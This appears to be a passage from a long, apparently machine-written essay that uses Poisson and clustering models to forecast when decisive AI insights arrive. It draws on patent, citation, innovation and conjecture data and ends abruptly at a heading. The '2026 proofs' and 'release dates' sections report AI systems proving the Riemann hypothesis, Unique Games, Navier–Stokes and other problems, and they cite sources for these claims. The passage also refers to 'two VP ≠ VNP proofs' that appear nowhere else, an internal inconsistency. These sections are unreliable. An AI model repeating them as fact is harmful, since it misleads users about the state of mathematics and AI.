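The equal-odds rule takes the number of attempts as given. John Huber studied how the attempts themselves arrive, using the patents of individual inventors. Huber (1998), in *Invention and Inventivity as a Special Kind of Creativity*, defined an inventor's inventivity as their rate of producing patents. In *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance*, his model takes the form

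$$P(\text{one product in time } t) = \varphi L t$$

where *L* is the person's ability and φ is a small constant for the field. This is the short-interval definition of a Poisson process, with φ*L* as the arrival rate.

A few inventors may hold very many patents because of cumulative advantage, in which each success brings money and reputation that make the next one easier, or because inventors differ from the start. Final totals can't separate these explanations, but patent dates can, because cumulative advantage makes a person's rate climb with experience. Huber (1998), in *Cumulative advantage and success‐breeds‐success*, found no such climb. Each inventor's patents followed a Poisson process, and the rates varied across inventors according to a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. Huber (2000), in *A statistical analysis of special cases of creativity*, extended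 the result to other kinds of creative work. Rates stayed constant over each career, with no more exceptions than chance would produce, and productivity across people followed an exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma.

If output per person follows an exponential distribution, the most productive tenth of people produce 33% of the output, and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) is exactly 0.5. Petersen and Penner (2014), in *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers*, measured a Gini coefficient of 0.48 for papers per researcher in 23 high-impact journals and 0.73 for citations. Citations were much more unequal than output, as one would expect if people differ in their hit ratios as well as in how much they write.

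Huber's constant rates probably don't apply to scientific papers. *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (2019) also models publication counts as a mixture of Poisson distributions, but with the chance of publishing again depending on what a researcher has already published. Physicists with highly cited work almost triple their yearly output over a career.

Inequality between inventors doesn't matter much for a field's arrival rate. Independent Poisson processes add up to another Poisson process even when their rates differ, so a field of a few prolific inventors and many occasional ones would produce no more clustering in time than a field of identical inventors with the same total rate. Extra clustering appears only when the individual rates change together, for instance when a new tool or a wave of funding reaches everybody at once.

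### The position of a scientist's best paper

If every paper has equal odds of success, a scientist's best one should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using 2,887 physicists who had written for the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. Each physicist's most cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication, was as likely to be the first as the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won his for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

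Most of these physicists did publish their best paper early or in mid-career. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation scores among each physicist's papers and left the publication dates alone. The best papers still appeared at the same ages, so changes in how many papers the physicists published were enough to explain the timing. The result also held in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same randomness outside science. Stanley Kubrick's highest-impact film came 30 years after he started, while Michael Jackson's biggest hit came earlier in his career.

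Incentives can break the pattern. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the timing of the best paper was random in every sample except one, which consisted of university faculty whose careers were aligned by the date they received tenure. A fixed deadline that affects many people at the same career stage can apparently change when their best work appears.

### The personal factor Q

Scientists can have different odds of a breakthrough even if its position within a career is random. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all physicists' papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model mispredicted how the citations of a physicist's best paper rise with output, and it could not explain why physicists with a very big hit also tended to have other well-cited papers.

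Their second model gives each scientist a personal factor *Q*:

$$c = Q\,p$$

Here *c* is a paper's ten-year citation count and *p* is the potential of the project, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution. *Q* measures how well a given scientist turns that potential into citations, and it stays stable over a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of the career by no more than chance would explain.

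On a logarithmic scale, the estimated variance is 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. *Q* still has a large effect on rare successes. In this model, a paper by a scientist with the median *Q* has about a 1-in-5,700 chance of passing 200 citations. For a scientist whose *Q* is one standard deviation (58%) higher, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. If all scientists published equally often, the top tenth by *Q* would write about 60% of the papers with more than 200 citations, and the bottom half would write about 5%.

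Writing more papers therefore helps some scientists much more than others. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the best paper of a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2, and more than 50 for a scientist with a *Q* of 10. When they ranked physicists by different measures, *Q* was the best at identifying Nobel laureates and the number of papers was the worst.

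The estimates also contradict the strict version of equal odds. *Q* and output are positively correlated, and the figures imply that a physicist who published twice as much had a *Q* about 20% higher on average. Simonton nevertheless welcomed the study, saying in UC Davis' *Research On Scientific Success Expands On Dean Simonton's Findings* that he had looked at the upper end of achievement and that the physicists' data had given similar results from the bottom up. The two sides agree about what happens within a career but differ on comparisons between people, where output is the main factor in Simonton's rule but not in the *Q* model.

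It is unclear what *Q* measures. Sinatra and colleagues could not trace it to a single cause, and they note that education, institution or subfield size might affect it. Citation copying may also play a part. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A simple model of random copying cannot reproduce the stable differences between physicists, but Simkin (2021) shows in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that an upgraded one could. If copying does help produce these differences, *Q* would partly measure who already gets cited, and a field would gain less from recruiting people with a high *Q* than the *Q* model implies.

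### Hot streaks

Testing only the position of a person's best paper can miss good periods in a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined the timing of the three most successful works by each of 20,040 scientists, 6,233 film directors and 3,480 artists. Individually, each work fell at a random point in the career, but the three fell close together far more often than expected by chance.

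To explain this, Liu and colleagues let the typical quality of a person's work rise for a while and then fall back, instead of staying constant as in the random model. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such hot streak. Most had only one, which typically lasted about four years and could begin at any point in their career. People did not produce more during their streaks, so counting their papers would not help predict one. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found the same clustering among the most-cited papers of Nobel laureates, and the clusters disappeared when the order of the papers was shuffled.

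Hot streaks mean that an individual's odds of a breakthrough change over time, but the field's rate of breakthroughs can stay nearly constant. If thousands of people have streaks that start independently, about the same number are in a streak at any time. The field's rate would vary more if streaks started together, or if only a few dozen people were capable of a decisive insight, because then one person's streak would raise it noticeably. AI may be closer to the second case than physics is, since only a few laboratories can afford the largest experiments.

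### From attempts to a field's arrival rate

Suppose a field has *R* researchers who each write *w* papers a year, and each paper has an independent chance *p* of being decisive. The arrival rate is

$$\lambda = R\,w\,p$$

With 10,000 researchers each writing two papers a year, and a probability *p* of 1 in 100,000 that any one paper is decisive, the expected rate is 0.2 decisive papers a year. When successes are this rare, they form a Poisson process almost regardless of how regularly the papers appear. Even if exactly 20,000 papers came out every year, the chance that none was decisive would be (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or 82%, which matches the Poisson probability to several decimal places.

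Doubling output to 40,000 papers would raise the rate to 0.4 and halve the mean wait from 5 years to 2.5, if *p* stayed the same. *Does Quantity Make a Difference* (2015) makes essentially this argument for science as a whole. It finds that researchers with more papers also have a greater number of highly cited ones, and concludes that a more productive research system will produce more breakthroughs. The step from people to systems is large, because comparing researchers at one time can't show how everyone's odds would change if the whole field published twice as many papers.

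Patent data suggest that the odds of a breakthrough per attempt can fall. *The Creativity Decline* (Kalyani, 2022) measures the creativity of US patents by the share of two-word phrases that had not appeared in any earlier patent. Filings rose steadily over the decades while this share dropped sharply, and only the creative patents were associated with significant gains in firms' productivity. Multiplying the number of patents by an old hit ratio would therefore have predicted far too many important inventions. Changes in how lawyers write patents could explain part of the drop, but the link to productivity suggests that they don't explain all of it.

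Three mechanisms could have the same effect in AI. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, which in Price's apple model cuts the gain from doubled effort to 37%. New researchers may have a lower *Q* than existing ones. If a field doubled by adding only people like those in the lower half of the *Q* distribution, its output would double but its highly cited papers would increase by only about 10%. The odds may also depend on compute. Some gains, like the Transformer's, grow with scale, so a team that can run only small experiments may test a decisive idea and see a modest gain. If *p* rises with the square root of the compute available per paper, doubling the number of papers on a fixed stock of chips multiplies the rate of breakthroughs by 1.41 instead of 2. The narrowing of attention that Lu and colleagues describe would have a similar effect.

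| Effect of doubling output from 20,000 papers a year | Decisive insights a year | Mean wait (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds per paper stay the same | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.3–5.8 |
| Compute stays fixed, square-root effect | 0.28 | 3.5 | 0.4–8.1 |
| Searchers duplicate each other, as in Price's model | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.4–8.4 |
| Newcomers resemble the lower half by *Q* | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.5–10.5 |
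| Odds per paper fall by half | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.5–11.5 |

### The missing test in AI

No one appears to have tested the equal-odds rule on AI researchers. Sinatra and colleagues studied seven disciplines, but not computer science, and Huber studied inventors with patents. A test would be harder in AI than in physics, because large teams write many of the important papers, companies keep some methods secret, and counting ten years of citations for each paper would exclude those published after 2016, including the Transformer paper.

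If the number of AI papers has doubled every three years, papers from the nine years after the Transformer make up seven-eighths of all AI papers ever written. Under equal odds, there would be a seven-in-eight chance that the most important paper was among them. Most researchers would probably still name the Transformer paper as the most important. This rough check counts somewhat against constant odds, but it is a single case, and people take years to recognize an important paper.

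Waiting for more insights would not settle the matter soon either. Suppose output doubles to 40,000 papers a year. Over ten years, the expected number of decisive insights is four if the odds per paper have held and two if they have halved. But four or more would still occur 14% of the time if the odds had halved, and two or fewer would occur 24% of the time if they had held.

The hit ratio is hard to estimate because the only evidence for it is the same short list of insights. At 20,000 papers a year, the 80% range for λ of 0.07 to 0.35 becomes a range for *p* of 0.35 to 1.75 per 100,000, so both ranges span a factor of five. Counting papers rather than years helps a forecaster adjust the rate when output changes, but it adds no information about the original rate.

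Even a forecaster who knew the old hit ratio exactly could predict the date of the next decisive insight only roughly. Suppose output has just doubled, and the hit ratio is equally likely to have stayed the same or halved. The 80% interval for the wait until the next insight is then about 0.4 to 8.8 years, compared with 0.3 to 5.8 years if the forecaster knew the ratio had stayed the same.

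## Historical counts of innovations and proofs

Three breakthroughs in 14 years are too few to show whether decisive AI insights arrive at a steady rate, at a rising rate or in clusters. Records of major innovations and mathematical proofs are much longer and allow such tests, though neither is about AI. Economists have dated major innovations from the 1760s onward, and mathematicians usually know the years in which a famous conjecture was posed and settled.

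### How economists compile the lists

Interest in dating innovations goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1939 that radical innovations drive the long swings of the economy. Later researchers took him to mean that major innovations arrive in clusters about 50 years apart, but Silverberg thinks it highly unlikely that Schumpeter believed this. Schumpeter claimed that one radical innovation can attract a swarm of imitations and improvements, whereas the researchers who cited him tested whether unrelated radical innovations come close together. In AI, the thousands of papers that built on the Transformer fit Schumpeter's claim, but they are not evidence that the next decisive insight will follow soon after the last.

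Gerhard Mensch started most of the modern debate in 1975, using dates from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. Critics objected that the book's cases were never meant as a representative sample and that it dealt more with inventions (the first working version of something) than with innovations (its first commercial use). Alfred Kleinknecht later pooled several lists and counted an innovation once for each list that included it, as a rough measure of importance. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen merged two lists, counted each innovation only once, and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed.

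Kleinknecht's weighting can create apparent clusters. Suppose innovations arrive as a Poisson process and every one is on two lists, so each is counted twice. Doubling each year's count doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, which makes the variance twice the mean. A test for overdispersion would then indicate strong clustering even though the arrivals were independent.

De Groot and Franses (2005) use Silverberg and Verspagen's merged list in *Cycles in basic innovations*, but they acknowledge that the compilers' tastes affect what is on it, that the line between basic and minor innovations is partly arbitrary, and that its last years are unreliable.

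Dates of innovations also depend on business decisions. Mensch found that inventions were more randomly spread over time than innovations. He argued that companies set inventions aside while existing products sell well and develop them only when profits fall. Jacob Schmookler's patent data suggested the opposite, that inventive activity follows rising demand. Silverberg suggests that both could be right, because Mensch studied radical innovations and patents mostly record small ones. A list of product launches can therefore show clusters that were absent from the underlying ideas. A list of AI insights dated by the release of the models that used them would have the same problem.

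### Tests for clustering

Few people noticed the earliest good test, a 1974 paper by Devendra Sahal. According to Silverberg, it compared innovation counts to a Poisson process a year before Mensch's book and was methodologically better than most later work. However, Sahal's series were too short to provide much evidence about 50-year waves.

Many later studies made their clusters look stronger by choosing the periods to compare after seeing the data. If 20 decades each have a Poisson count averaging 10, the busiest decade will typically have about 16 innovations and the quietest about 5. A researcher who uses these counts to divide history into "high" and "low" periods will find a large difference between them, although the underlying rate never changed. Silverberg and Lehnert made this objection in 1993 to Kleinknecht and Solomou, who had divided their series according to an existing dating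 of the long waves.

Silverberg and Lehnert used tests designed for Poisson counts and found that the arrival rate of major innovations rose exponentially, by 0.5% to 1% a year depending on the list, which means it doubled every 69 to 139 years. After they removed this trend, the variance was still significantly above the mean, though by much less than before. The slowly rising rate therefore explains most of the apparent clustering, but not all of it.

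In 2003 Silverberg and Verspagen fitted trends of several shapes to counts of major innovations and compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial one, which adds random clustering. The negative binomial model with a curved trend fit clearly best, so the clusters are real. But they found no evidence that the clusters recurred at regular intervals, or that a busy period made the following years busy too. On this evidence, nobody can predict clusters of major innovations from the dates of earlier ones.

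This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that the number of new ideas in computer science jumps after each breakthrough. The two results may be compatible if a breakthrough sets off many small ideas without bringing the next breakthrough closer. Silverberg also describes a model in which inventors explore a space of possible technologies and clustering appears without any outside cause. In that model, more radical innovations are more clustered, which would explain why patent counts look smooth and counts of radical innovations look jumpy. If AI is similar, its decisive insights should be more clustered than its small efficiency gains.

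Clustering makes both very low and very high counts more likely. If insights average two a decade, a Poisson model gives a 14% chance of a decade with none and a 5% chance of a decade with five or more. Under a negative binomial model with a variance of 3 instead of 2, these chances rise to 20% and 9%. The trend that Silverberg and Lehnert found matters much less over a single decade. At 1% growth a year, the expected number of insights rises from 2 to 2.1.

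### The dispute over cycles

De Groot and Franses analyzed the same merged list and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that innovations follow five overlapping cycles. Their series has 213 yearly counts, from 1764 to 1976, each between 0 and 8. They treated each count as a Poisson variable with the expected value

$$\mu_t = \exp\left(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 t + \sum_i \left[\beta_i \sin\frac{2\pi t}{C_i} + \gamma_i \cos\frac{2\pi t}{C_i}\right]\right)$$

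where *t* counts the years and $C_i$ is the length of a cycle. The trend came out at 1.05% a year, close to the top of Silverberg and Lehnert's range. Without the cycles, it takes the expected count from about 0.3 innovations in 1764 to about 2.8 in 1976.

To find the cycles, de Groot and Franses fitted the trend plus one cycle, trying each whole-year length from 1 to 66 years, and kept the five lengths that fit best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They then fitted all five together and concluded that the data contain cycles of these lengths.

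Two of the five cycles are weak even when each is tested alone. The p-value of a cycle is the chance of seeing one at least that strong in data without cycles, and it is 0.112 for the 13-year cycle and 0.341 for the 34-year cycle. The other three look convincing, at 0.0082 for 5 years, 0.0046 for 24 and 0.0001 for 61. But these p-values are valid only if the cycle lengths were chosen before anyone looked at the data. Neighboring long cycles are almost indistinguishable over 213 years, so the 66 fits amount to perhaps 25 separate tries. In 25 tries on data without cycles, the chance of at least one p-value as low as the 5-year cycle's is about 19%, and as low as the 24-year cycle's about 11%.

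The 61-year cycle remains significant after this correction, with a p-value of about 0.25%, but the data cover only three and a half such cycles. De Groot and Franses also assumed that the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen found a curved trend, and a long cycle can fit the curvature that a straight line misses. The p-values also assume that the variance of the counts equals their mean. If the variance were really 1.5 times the mean, the p-value of 0.0001 would become about 0.002, and the chance of such a result in 25 tries without any cycle would be about 5%.

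The comparison with economic history also gives little evidence that innovations come in cycles. De Groot and Franses expected innovations to peak when the economy's long wave was at its lowest. This held from 1883 to 1970, but between 1750 and 1850 the low points of the two series coincided. Long economic waves also don't require cycles in innovation. In Silverberg and Lehnert's model, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, and investment in each new technology still creates irregular economic swings of 40 to 60 years.

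The case that innovations cluster at irregular intervals is stronger than the case for a regular cycle, although Silverberg was reviewing his own work. A fair test of the 61-year cycle would use innovations made after 1976, since the cycle implies a peak around 2002 and a low around 2032. The test would need a list of recent innovations compiled to the same standard.

### How long conjectures stay open

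Lists of innovations contain only successes. A list of mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true before anyone has proved them, also includes problems that nobody has solved yet. It can therefore be used to estimate directly the chance that an open problem will be solved in a given year.

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used this idea in *New Scientist*. They looked at how long 18 solved problems had been open and estimated a probability of about 50% that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP, which Stephen Cook posed in 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Readers objected that the estimate used only solved problems. Another critic pointed out that it assumed mathematics had always progressed at the same speed, although there are now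 many more mathematicians, with better tools.

To see how much the first objection matters, suppose that mathematicians posed 1,000 conjectures a century ago and have had a 1% chance of solving each open one every year since. They will have solved about 632 by now, after an average of 42 years. Looking only at those 632 would suggest that a conjecture takes 42 years to solve on average, when the true figure is 100. The correct method divides the number of solutions by the total years that all the conjectures have spent open, including the 368 still unsolved, which gives 632 / 63,200, or 0.01 a year.

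Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with open problems included. They started from Wikipedia's list of conjectures, looked up when each was posed and when it was settled, if it had been, and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

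Growth was their main difficulty. The number of conjectures on the list had been growing by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, close to the 1.8% growth of the world population. They used population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, which they admit probably understates it. With so much growth, most conjectures are young, and a young conjecture cannot have waited long. If *f*(τ) is the true probability of a wait of τ years, and *a* is the growth rate of new conjectures, then the waits that a historian sees among solved conjectures follow

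$$P(\tau) \propto e^{-a\tau} f(\tau)$$

If *a* is 0.02, a wait of 150 years appears about a seventh as often as a wait of 50 years, even if the two are equally likely. Any distribution with a long tail will therefore look as if it has a short one. If the true average wait is 100 years, the solved conjectures in a list growing at this rate will have an average wait of only about 33 years.

The same reasoning explains where the estimated rate comes from. If λ is the yearly chance of solving an open conjecture, *O* the number of open ones and *S* the number already settled, mathematicians settle λ*O* conjectures a year. Once the whole list is growing steadily, the settled part grows by *aS* a year, so

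$$\lambda = a\,\frac{S}{O}$$

Hisano and Sornette left out waits of less than 20 years because they suspected that the list missed many of them. The remaining 42 settled and 80 open conjectures give a rate of 0.02 × 42/80, or 0.0105 a year. Their simulations gave a similar result, with a best fit of 0.01 a year and an average wait of 100 years. Using all 144 conjectures would give a rate of 0.014 a year and an average wait of 70 years.

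The list seems to be badly incomplete. If its growth and the rate of 0.01 are both right, it should have included about 65 open conjectures less than 20 years old alongside the 80 older ones, but it had only 4. Mathematicians presumably pose many conjectures that become famous only if they stay unsolved for decades, so the ones solved quickly never get onto a list like this.

Hisano and Sornette could not reject a constant rate, but this does not show that the rate is constant. They also fitted three other distributions, and none did significantly better or worse. The table compares the four. The third column gives the implied chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024, counting from 1971, and the fourth gives the same chance given that the problem was still open in 2012.

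| Fitted distribution | Average wait (years) | Solved by 2024, counted from 1971 | Solved by 2024, given open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant rate) | 100 | 41% | 11% |
| Lognormal | 137 | 42% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 72 | 42% | 21% |
| Burr type III | infinite | 68% | 9% |

Data on 144 conjectures over several centuries are consistent with an average wait anywhere from 72 years to infinity. A constant rate is at least plausible, partly because the numbers of conjectures and mathematicians have grown at about the same pace, which would keep the effort per conjecture roughly level. If that is the reason, the yearly rate would rise once the number of mathematicians grew faster than the number of conjectures, so it matters here too whether the rate is measured per year or per unit of effort.

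### The P versus NP forecasts

Hisano and Sornette forecast a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, and concluded that Arbesman and Courtland's 50% estimate had been rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

The 41% appears to be a mistake. They describe it as combining the rate of 0.01 a year with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone gives this figure over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, since 1 − $e^{-0.53}$ is 41%. That is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved by 2024, for someone who does not know what happened in between. By 2012, P versus NP was known to have gone unsolved for 41 years. A constant-rate process is memoryless, so only the 12 remaining years count, and the chance is 1 − $e^{-0.12}$, or 11%. If the rate grows by 2% a year from 2012, the chance rises only to 13%. Arbesman and Courtland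 also worked from a cumulative curve of waiting times and may have made the same error.

P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024. One miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast, which should fail half the time. It slightly favors the corrected figure, because a problem is 1.5 times as likely to stay open under an 11% forecast as under a 41% one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the two forecasting methods would take about eight problems with similar forecasts, all still open at the deadline.

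The constant rate did reasonably well for a while. For the 84 conjectures that were open in 2012, it predicts about 0.8 solutions a year, or 6.5 from 2012 through 2019. Mathematicians proved at least nine conjectures of similar fame in those years, including the Willmore conjecture in geometry (2012), the weak Goldbach conjecture about sums of three primes (2013) and the sensitivity conjecture in computer science (2019). They also disproved others, such as Hedetniemi's conjecture about coloring networks. Some of these may not have been among the 84, but if the predicted rate were correct, chance would produce nine or more solutions about one time in five.

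### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous problems, and the constant rate no longer held. Hisano and Sornette do not name their 84 open conjectures, so the number settled in 2026 can only be estimated, but at least four conjectures of that kind were.

Lech Mazur proved Sendov's conjecture, about the roots of polynomials, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no fast method can even slightly beat the standard approximations (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On November 20 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper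 by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*).

If all four were among the 84, a constant rate would produce a year with four or more solutions only about once in 90 years. Searching a long record for its most unusual year would eventually turn up one like that. But 2026 is also the year AI models became good enough to find such proofs, which distinguishes it regardless of the count.

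A list fixed in advance gives a cleaner test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003, and the other six were still open at the start of 2026. At a rate of 0.01 per year for each problem, the chance that two or more would be solved that year was about 1 in 690. The Riemann hypothesis was solved, and apparently so was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's AI-generated Navier–Stokes solution from September allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, and Li and colleagues report that the institute described the problem as apparently settled.

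The October release, the Riemann proof and the two VP ≠ VNP proofs on a single day all fell within seven weeks. Together with the Millennium problems, they make a constant rate hard to defend for 2026. The break from a constant rate also answers a doubt about AI's earlier successes, that it might be solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

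Yudkowsky added that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. At a constant rate that gave an even chance of a proof within nine years, the chance of one in the following week would have been about 1 in 700. The forecasters had already seen the Navier–Stokes and Unique Games results. Apparently they treated these as separate pieces of luck, or expected the Riemann hypothesis to be much harder, when a single cause had raised the odds of all three results.

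The new rate is hard to estimate, for the same reason that the rate of AI insights is. Four solutions among roughly 75 open conjectures give an estimate of about 0.05 per conjecture per year, with an 80% range of 0.02 to 0.09, or two to nine times the old rate. This estimate assumes a constant rate throughout 2026, but three of the four solutions came after the beginning of October. The rate could also fall again. If each new model quickly solves the problems within its reach and leaves the rest, proofs will come in a burst after its release and then slow down until a stronger model arrives.

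The proofs also show that one discovery can settle several entries at once. The Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, a separate conjecture about how fast a certain function can grow, so any list that included both lost two open problems on the same day. A discovery can also settle only part of an entry. The Jacobian conjecture, about when a system of polynomial equations can be undone, is now known to be false in three or more dimensions but is still open in two. Someone counting solutions could record this as one, half or none.

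For AI insights, this history is mainly a warning that rates can change abruptly. Nothing in centuries of data pointed to what happened in 2026, because the cause was a new kind of searcher. A forecaster can allow for such a change without knowing its date. Suppose that decisive insights in AI arrive at 0.2 a year and that each year there is a 5% chance that the rate permanently rises to 2. The median wait for the next insight falls from 3.5 years to 2.9, and the 80% interval goes from 0.5–11.5 years to about 0.5–9.3. The effect is modest because the next insight usually arrives before the rate changes, but the change matters far more for later insights.

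Proofs may also be a poor guide to progress in training methods. A computer can check a proof step by step, and a model can try thousands of arguments with little compute. Testing a new training method takes more compute because it requires training models, and the gain may be visible only at large scale. A jump in the rate of proofs therefore doesn't imply an equal jump in the rate of algorithmic insights, even if the same models do both kinds of work.

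### Release dates and discovery dates

The publication date of an AI proof doesn't reliably show when the proof was found. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, on October 6, 2026, so a count by publication date would record 372 discoveries on that day.

OpenAI's internal model produced the 372 families over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, the company began training the model on August 28, and the model had already solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, along with the Navier–Stokes problem. If the families arrived evenly over the 39 days between the start of training and the release, the pace was about ten a day. Those 39 days are an upper limit on the period of discovery, so the pace may have been higher.

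Batches distort counts in the same way as Kleinknecht's double entries, but much more strongly. If results are published in batches of size *b*, and the batches follow a Poisson process, the variance of the count is *b* times its mean. Batches of 372 would make a perfectly regular stream of discoveries appear to have 372 times the variance of a Poisson process. Any test for clustering would then measure the company's publishing habits. Earlier in the year, before the October release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had also announced ten results together, after people had worked with the model to write them up.

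Other results have more than one plausible date. OpenAI published a faster method for matrix multiplication in October and, on November 24, a proof that the method's exponent of 9/4 cannot be improved, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Only the proof settled the question of the exponent. The Navier–Stokes problem is similarly ambiguous. Williams reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's from September, without the outside force.

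Some of the October results were soon superseded. One of them, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), established a zero-free region for the Riemann zeta function, an area where the function never equals zero. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on a single line, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis six weeks later made that result a special case of a much stronger one. A list of notable advances compiled on October 7 would have included it, but one compiled in December might not.

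The release includes the number of attempts, which historical lists lack. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If each family of results corresponds to one solved problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, and if each manuscript does, on about 18%. Because the failures are counted too, this is a hit ratio, which nobody has for decisive insights in AI. It still depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, which could have been easier or harder than a typical open question.

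The compute figures suggest that the arrival of such results is better measured against compute than calendar time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Even if all 722 manuscripts needed that much, the total would be about 2,200 hours, which a company running many copies at once could finish within a day. Failed attempts would add to this, but when a problem was solved still depended mostly on when a capable enough model existed and when somebody decided to run it on that problem.

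In September, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and compute behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on private models. OpenAI published average compute and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Start and finish times for each problem would let a statistician reconstruct the actual sequence of discoveries.

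Without such records, tests for acceleration can give badly wrong results. Li and colleagues assume an ideal observer who sees every idea and its arrival time, but note that real observers see manuscripts, experiments, model releases and incomplete checks. A test based on the gaps between arrivals would treat the October release as 372 ideas arriving at the same moment, followed by a sudden halt. A list of algorithmic insights could have the same problem, because AI companies also hold back new methods and reveal several at once when they publish a model.

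## AI's own record: dated breakthroughs and efficiency curves

Nobody has a list of AI breakthroughs as long as the lists of innovations and conjectures. Lu and colleagues name three in 14 years: AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, and large language models, whose cycle they date from 2022. Only the last two count toward the rate, because the 14 years begin with AlexNet, and an event that starts the period gives no information about how long the next one takes. The rate is therefore 2/14, or 0.14 a year, and the mean wait is seven years. Counting all three would give 0.21 a year, which is too high.

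### The count and its interval

At that rate, the chance of at least one more decisive insight within five years is

$$1 - e^{-5 \times 2/14} = 51\%$$

Two breakthroughs in 14 years leave the rate very uncertain. The exact 95% Poisson confidence interval runs from one breakthrough per 58 years to one per 1.9 years, so the chance of another within five years could be anywhere from 8% to 92%.

A forecaster who averages over all possible rates, starting with no opinion about their order of magnitude, gets 46% and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 30 years for the next arrival. Also counting AlexNet would cut the upper end to 16 years.

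Adding or dropping one event also changes the answer a lot. A forecaster could count large language models and the Transformer as one event, or add reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. The Chinchilla rule is a weaker candidate.

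| Breakthroughs after AlexNet, 2012–2026 | Chance of another within 5 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Transformer only) | 30% | 1–86% |
| 2 (plus large language models) | 51% | 8–92% |
| 3 (plus reasoning models) | 66% | 20–96% |
| 4 (plus Chinchilla) | 76% | 32–97% |

Starting the window in 1990, when Lu and colleagues' papers begin, lowers the estimate to about one in three, based on three breakthroughs in 36 years. But Lu and colleagues did not set out to list breakthroughs from before 2012. The three omit the LSTM, which dates from 1997, so the count for the early years is too low.

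Estimating the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction requires about 23 events, which would take roughly 160 years to accumulate at one every seven years. Longer lists exist, such as the one the Median Group compiled for a forecasting model, but they are longer because they include lesser insights.

The three breakthroughs are also suspiciously evenly spaced, with gaps of five years, five years, and four years so far. If the later two had fallen at random within those 14 years, the chance that no gap would be shorter than four years is only 1 in 49. This could mean that a decisive insight needs several stages, which would make waits more regular than a Poisson process allows. It could also be because people who compile short lists tend to merge breakthroughs that come close together. The result also depends on how the breakthroughs are dated. Dating large language models from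 GPT-3 in 2020 makes the gaps five, three and six years, and the chance that none would be shorter than three years is about 1 in 8.

### The wager on the Transformer

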